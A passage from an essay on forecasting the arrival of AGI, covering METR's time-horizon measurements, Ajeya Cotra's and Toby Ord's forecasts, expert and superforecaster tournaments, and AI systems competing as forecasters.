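The group then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. It could not reach a firm conclusion about why its earlier model had failed. The group worked quickly and candidly, but a date that can move by a year or more in three months is too unstable to treat as a deadline.

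### METR's time horizons

METR's chart requires fewer assumptions. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) built it by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. The best models' time horizon at the time was about an hour and was doubling roughly every seven months.

Many forecasters came to rely on the METR chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs, and that it introduced many people to the case for taking AI seriously.

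Progress then became faster than the original trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR has had to change its tasks over time. The original ones mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the measured trend became faster. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* compares the new rate of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024. For the November report, METR added even longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Comparing figures from different versions can therefore be misleading. In January the longest measured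 time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for a model released about a year before the November report. Going from that to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling time of nearly five months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The main difficulty is that too few test tasks remain that AI models fail. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

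Longer tasks are expensive to build because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time METR has built such a set, AI may be able to do most of the tasks.

Outside analysts have found METR's time horizon trend more reliable than the individual measurements. METR originally treated the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although some times were averages of a few attempts and others were guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.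 The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that AI is gaining ability in equal steps. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line on METR's chart assumes that no later range of task lengths is unusually easy or hard.

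### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Short-range forecasts give a more direct test. In January 2026, Cotra posted several numerical predictions for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. One was for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

| Measure | Starting point | Cotra's median for December 2026 | 20th–80th percentile | Latest figure |
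|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Up to 27 hours (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given | 174 (November) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone (July) |

The index score comes from Epoch AI and the July revenue from Benjamin Todd's count. The index has already risen 20 points, a third more than Cotra expected for the whole year. Revenue will probably finish above her median too, since two of the three companies had almost reached it by July.

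Her time-horizon forecast is harder to judge. By early March she thought her January forecast of 24 hours was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's published figure of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast. But her March guess was about the kind of software task METR used at the time, and the published figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so we can't use it to tell which forecast was right.

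Cotra's errors on benchmarks have also changed direction. Her 2025 predictions were too high on almost every benchmark, though too low on revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion and was actually $30.5 billion. Her 2026 prediction for the benchmark index was too low, so lowering it to correct for her 2025 errors would have made it less accurate.

In January she had sorted ten tasks into those AI would probably achieve that year and those it probably would not. When she scored them in August, she estimated that AI was reaching them 30–50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A Claude model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress on practical organisation and video was roughly as expected. AI was still far from able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, and she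 could not tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She did not think the August results automatically required her to raise that estimate, because she had chosen the ten tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### From benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters can check a benchmark prediction within months. To predict a date for AGI from a benchmark, they also have to decide what level of performance would amount to AGI, which they can't determine from past data. The table shows when an AI's time horizon would reach each of three possible levels, starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

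| Time horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | June 2032 |

The dates span nearly five years even though every row starts from the same measurement. If that measurement were off by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the faster column would move by only about four months. Measuring today's models more precisely would therefore help much less than knowing which row to use. All the rows may be wrong. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Cotra doubts that time horizons make sense for very long projects, because people usually divide a year's work into shorter tasks.

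This is why the group now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times, while the group's full model gives 32. In the simple version of their method, that difference moves the forecast by only three or four months. But nobody knows what the speedup is today. In August Kokotajlo used a figure of 2 times, which leads to an automated coder in about May 2028. He treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, which would give spring 2030, and Anthropic's own staff had reported about 4, which would give autumn 2027. The new method makes the target clearer but leaves today's speedup as the larger uncertainty, which is still an improvement because researchers can measure it by experiment.

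Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work, such as using good judgement. In one test in METR's November report, AI models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none, including the two that lead its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

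These weaknesses may be linked to how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. A high benchmark score might also hide how much ability a model still lacks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better, since a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any.

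*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI improves at real work as fast as the trend implies, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. The more serious problem, according to Naam, is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

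### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad timelines*, written in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates, rather than trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. Someone confident of a narrow range has to assume that well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Those people come from different fields, and no one person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

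Ord also points out that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but at that time his 80% interval for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. In American presidential terms, Ord calculates, this is a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A minister who heard "four years" would probably prepare for AI to arrive in three to five. Ord thinks that telling the minister "no idea when it will happen" would understate what Kokotajlo knows but be less misleading.

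Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle governments to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the experts to agree, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are very close, when only crude, hurried measures will be possible.

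Instead, he wants a mix of work. He thinks governments, universities and charities should do more to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or building a movement. Some of these projects would suit a world very different from today's, since by 2035 there could be different leading companies, much higher unemployment and a stronger Chinese chip industry.

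Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive first at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

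One commenter accepted the broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because they would have more leverage, as described earlier, and because AI that arrives early would be more dangerous. The commenter also expected work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI arrives later, while slow projects would be less useful if AI arrives early. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. If automation by then would make a book too late to be useful, that estimate halves the book's expected value.

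Ord accepts that neglect can make urgent work more valuable, sometimes by more than the risk of being too late reduces its value. Their disagreement is partly about dates and partly about leverage, which varied from person to person in Forethought's estimates. Another commenter doubted that specialists are well prepared for AI arriving early, because research on problems other than alignment rarely explains how anyone would solve them in time.

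The events of November 2026 mostly support Ord's claim that the disagreement will last. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects revisions by prominent forecasters after METR's report on Anthropic, but it also has a section on the many sceptics. Still, new evidence can greatly change the chance of arrival in the next few years, which many of the decisions discussed earlier depend on, even while the range of possible dates stays wide. Early in the year, Kokotajlo gave about a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by the end of 2028. In November, he and his colleagues gave chances of 35% to 65% for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. The two descriptions refer to much the same level of AI, and the later forecast allows one year less for it to arrive.

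The biggest reason for this change was METR's access to Anthropic's internal evidence. The corrected biological anchors model also depended on new measurements. Based on this record, spending an extra month measuring AI's effect on research is likely to narrow the uncertainty more than spending it refining a model.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to count and no such theory, so their estimates rest on personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't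 show that someone can forecast an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

Forecasts of AGI dates are somewhat easier to test than forecasts of extinction risk, because forecasters can check their predictions of earlier steps. But they have no past arrivals of AGI to count and no accepted theory for deciding which row of the time-horizon table is right. Much of the objection therefore applies to timelines too.

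Astral Codex Ten answers a cruder version of this complaint, that probabilities are meaningless and only hide ignorance. It argues that Cotra's model contained real information, because with the right rate of algorithmic progress it would have produced a date close to today's forecasts six years earlier. This is encouraging, but nobody could have known in 2020 which input to correct, and today's forecasts may also be wrong. The blog is more convincing when it points out that people who dismissed the model as uncertain often went on to assume that AGI was far away, when it could equally have been closer than the model suggested.

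The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that governments can't avoid making a judgement about timelines. Legislators who choose a law that will take four years to come into force are judging that four years is soon enough, even if nobody writes down a probability. If they do state one, other people can challenge it and the legislators can revise it. The objection is stronger when a government could choose a measure that works on any timeline than when its decision has to depend on the date.

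Their objection also applies to policies that depend on a precise number. The funder in the previous section should switch from the slow plan to the fast one when the chance of AGI within five years passes 38.5%. Suppose one expert puts that chance at 60% and another puts it at 10%. If the funder weights them equally, the average is 35% and the slow plan is better. If the funder gives the first expert 60% of the weight, the average is 40% and the fast plan is better. The choice then depends on a small difference in how much the funder trusts each expert.

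## Which forecasters have been most accurate about AI?

For a fair comparison, forecasters have to answer the same questions at about the same time, and the organisers have to set the scoring rule in advance. Few tests of AI forecasting meet these conditions. The best ones cover 2022 to 2026 and deal mostly with benchmark scores, company revenue and events that resolve within months.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

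From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

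The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across those 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and chance could explain the difference. But the experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

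| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results largely reflected a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, so they were not independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which greatly overstates their advantage. Even the experts gave each result less than an even chance.

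The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from general optimism about technology. They expected climate technology to advance faster than superforecasters did too, which made them less accurate on those questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

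Choosing between the groups mattered less than combining people's forecasts. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Individuals of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Even the median did not beat the second rule. These results cover all topics together, and many questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. A median also helps little when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as they did about AI.

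The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that collects new forecasts every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, many of them enthusiastic participants in earlier research. The institute has not published overall accuracy scores for the panel, but AI progress has already exceeded some of its forecasts, or come close.

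In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This was a small test, in which GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems. Even so, AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

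The panel made a similar mistake about METR's time horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

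The experts' forecast seems to have gone wrong because it matched METR's original trend, although METR had measured a faster one in January. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months, as in the original trend, reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 7.5 hours.

Superforecasters have become less cautious than they were in 2022. When the panel forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups halved. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

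Experts can also be very wrong as a group. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd, who follows AI closely, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

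### People who already expected fast progress

Respondents to an AI Digest survey did better on several benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, recruiting them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 421 people responded. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

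Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each forecast. If they judged their own uncertainty well, about 80% of these intervals should contain the result.

| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
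| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

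Across all seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right only because two errors offset each other. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before this news and about 10% too high after it.

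These respondents still seem to have forecast FrontierMath better than most members of the expert panel did. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most other members' forecasts. AI passed that level in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The newsletter's readers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, many of them months before Todd joined the panel. This is only one benchmark, and the readers were a self-selected group who mostly expected fast progress. In a year of slow progress, they might have done worse than the panel.

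Even these enthusiasts forecast only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low because it used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point.

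They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Some doubted that AI could invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training. Respondents did better on cybersecurity and on models' ability to act autonomously. They gave 60% and 65% chances that those ratings would rise, and both did.

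### Why short-range scores say little about AGI

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later timelines scored slightly better on average, 0.059 against −0.014, on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

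This result can't show which group is right about AGI, because people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 and another expects it in 2045, but both forecast 40% on FrontierMath. When AI scores 40.7%, both forecasts are excellent, but we haven't learned which AGI date is more likely to be right. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil is that Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how close AGI is.

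The survey could not have revealed much about very long timelines. Only about a tenth of respondents expected human-level machines after 2040, so most of the "later" group expected them in the 2030s. The results also cover only one year, so luck could have had a large effect on them.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore thinks short-range accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust. The tournament's long-range estimates were about risk rather than dates, but the same problem applies to AGI timelines.

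Better tests would cover what the two camps disagree about, such as whether higher benchmark scores lead to more useful work. The AI Digest question about revenue comes closest, since companies pay for AI they find useful. Revenue grew faster than most respondents expected, which is some evidence against the view that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's usefulness. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because a product can be worth billions without being close to AGI.

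### Choosing which predictions to score

A group's record also depends on which of its predictions someone checks. In October 2026, Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, especially superforecasters and the public. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted an event within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

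Todd began with the figures in an article he had published in March 2025, then added his formal forecasts for the expert panel and compared some of them with other members' answers. He also considered revenue forecasts, the *AI 2027* scenario and predictions about mathematics. He did not use one rule to combine these into a single score. Some of the evidence is exact probabilities, and some is a judgement about whether a statement was on track. The comparison between superforecasters and other panel members is therefore stronger than the verdict on company leaders, who rarely answer the same precisely worded questions.

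The timing of the review may also exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. Suppose one person forecasts that AI will score 30% on a benchmark at the end of 2026, and another forecasts 99%. If AI scores 94% in September, the first forecast is already too low, but nobody can tell until the end of the year whether the second is too high. By October, Todd could identify many forecasts that AI had passed, but few that it would fail to reach. His own forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

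A review with more questions about the wider economy would probably find smaller errors. Todd's most dramatic examples come from mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced especially fast. He notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Other ways of choosing predictions give a very different impression. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger collects what it considers the loudest public claims. Of the five it had settled by 4 September 2026, only one had come true, a forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human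 by the end of 2025. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's claim about AI replacing radiologists.

*2025 in AI predictions* also includes forecasts of much faster progress than occurred. One social media user said that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after about six more months of improvement. Miles Brundage expected AI in 2025 to be capable of causing a very serious incident. The review rates this forecast "likely false".

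The ledger and Todd can both be right about company leaders. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the ledger, but Todd would count it as only a little too optimistic. Attention-grabbing predictions are also more likely than a panel's typical forecast to be extreme, and therefore wrong.

It is unclear how to apply Todd's rule of thumb to a forecast of AGI, because leaders' short-range record doesn't show whether their error stays fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose a chief executive says AGI is three years away. If leaders tend to be up to a year too early, it would arrive in three to four years. But a six-month forecast that takes 18 months has taken three times as long as promised, and if the same proportion holds over longer periods, AGI could be nine years away.

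### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now compete with superforecasters, the people who did best in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute tests these systems on ForecastBench, which has "dataset" questions about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, and "market" questions from prediction platforms, which include one-off events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. A system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

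The superforecasters may still have been more accurate than the AI systems that were "statistically indistinguishable" from them, but the evidence was too weak to be sure. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the superforecasters about 41% of the time. For the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

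AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than most forecasters expected. Earlier in 2026, the median superforecaster on the expert panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. AI has not yet clearly beaten that score, so these forecasts could still prove correct, but the superforecasters' date looks better than the experts'.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024. AI systems have since improved and now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically. The institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although they normally work in teams and revise their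 forecasts.

The company also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on data that a computer can easily look up. It suspects that some systems copy existing forecasts. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices for a set of questions, the model's answers correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994).

According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), some superforecasters had also warned earlier in the year that a system might eventually beat the human score by luck, because the institute tests many systems every two weeks. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these criticisms, but the age of the human forecasts is a serious weakness. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

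A contest Metaculus ran between January and April 2026 avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the professionals' forecasts, and separately those of the top ten bots. It chose those bots by their results on other questions, to avoid picking ones that had been lucky on the shared questions. Typical questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

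The team of professionals narrowly beat the team of bots. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means the teams were equal (Metaculus 2026). They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

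The professionals' lead was even smaller in the summer contest, at 0.26 points, which is far too small to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Only four of the ten professionals beat every bot this time. Combining more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Combining a few of the best AI systems would probably give better forecasts than averaging every one available.

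In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that the models were now close. At that point, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, the summer Metaculus Cup.

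These results don't show that AI can forecast AI progress. Metaculus told its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for most questions, and a no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament. But it could be seriously misleading about AI, where forecasters have more often expected too little change than too much.

Long-range forecasts can also contain a hidden assumption about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the system gave a 7% chance, calling the goal extremely difficult "without transformative AI acceleration". Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. FutureSearch's answer, at least, seems to depend on an unstated forecast about transformative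 AI. If AI greatly speeds up medical research before 2040, all three answers could be far too low.

There is little evidence about how well AI handles conditional forecasts, such as how the date of AGI would change if countries agreed to limit computing power. Alexander writes that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can replay the same game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an international treaty.

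### Has anyone tested forecasts of AGI itself?

None of these tests has scored a forecast of AGI's arrival date. Metaculus's contests use questions that resolve within a few months. ForecastBench includes only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, so it can't test a probability distribution over years. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions that ask for a range of values, which would at least test the skill needed to forecast an arrival date.

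The expert panel's median date for AGI is 2050. AGI here means a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional who is better than nine in ten of their peers, at almost all non-physical work and for no more than five times the cost. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave this only an 80% chance, so multiplying the published probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast.

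| Year | Chance of arrival by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median on these figures is in the late 2050s rather than 2050, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

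The experts were also forecasting their colleagues' opinions, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will take five years to accept it should answer 2040. A question about the speed of AI progress caused similar confusion in an earlier survey. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that it had asked people to predict other panellists' views, and argued that many had probably misread it. The institute corrected its description of the results but said the error did not affect its main findings.

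The panel's poor record of forecasting benchmark results is some reason to suspect its AGI date is too late. The Forecasting Research Institute completed this survey in the same three weeks that AI nearly reached the panel's end-of-year time-horizon forecast. But an expert who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI could have badly underestimated progress on them and still be right about 2050.

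One question in the 2022 tournament will provide a limited test of whether experts or superforecasters are better at forecasting AGI. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom does so, experts will have given the result nine times as much probability as superforecasters did. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have given the result 99% and experts 91%, a difference too small to show much about which group is better.

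## For which purposes does the forecaster's expertise matter?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Miles Brundage expected to keep doing some timeline work himself and thought others with special knowledge and skills should too. He thought people without that expertise were more open to the charge of "wild speculation", particularly if they could have done something more obviously useful. He called this reputational argument his weakest and would use it only to break a tie.

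Brundage didn't say which knowledge or skills he meant. A forecaster might know a lot about AI, be good with probabilities, know the data and models well, or be credible to an audience. Few people have all four, and which ones matter depends on the aim of the timeline research.

### Four kinds of skill

Someone who knows AI well can judge whether a benchmark result matters, but may still be poor at predicting when things will happen. AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers asked about occupations gave significantly later dates, as in earlier surveys.

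Expertise in AI also doesn't cover everything that affects it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He did worse on politics and culture, where he expected a much bigger surge of AI propaganda than occurred and an internet split into ideological blocs. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. Its scenario has China centralising its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo thinks politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and nobody can forecast them by extending a line on a chart.

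Superforecasters are skilled with probabilities. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) calls even excellent forecasters an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions. Their skill is also becoming easier to get, because AI systems now roughly match them on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and Alexander puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. But he also thinks the techniques that work in other fields seem to break down when applied to AI progress, so easy access to probabilities may help least with timelines.

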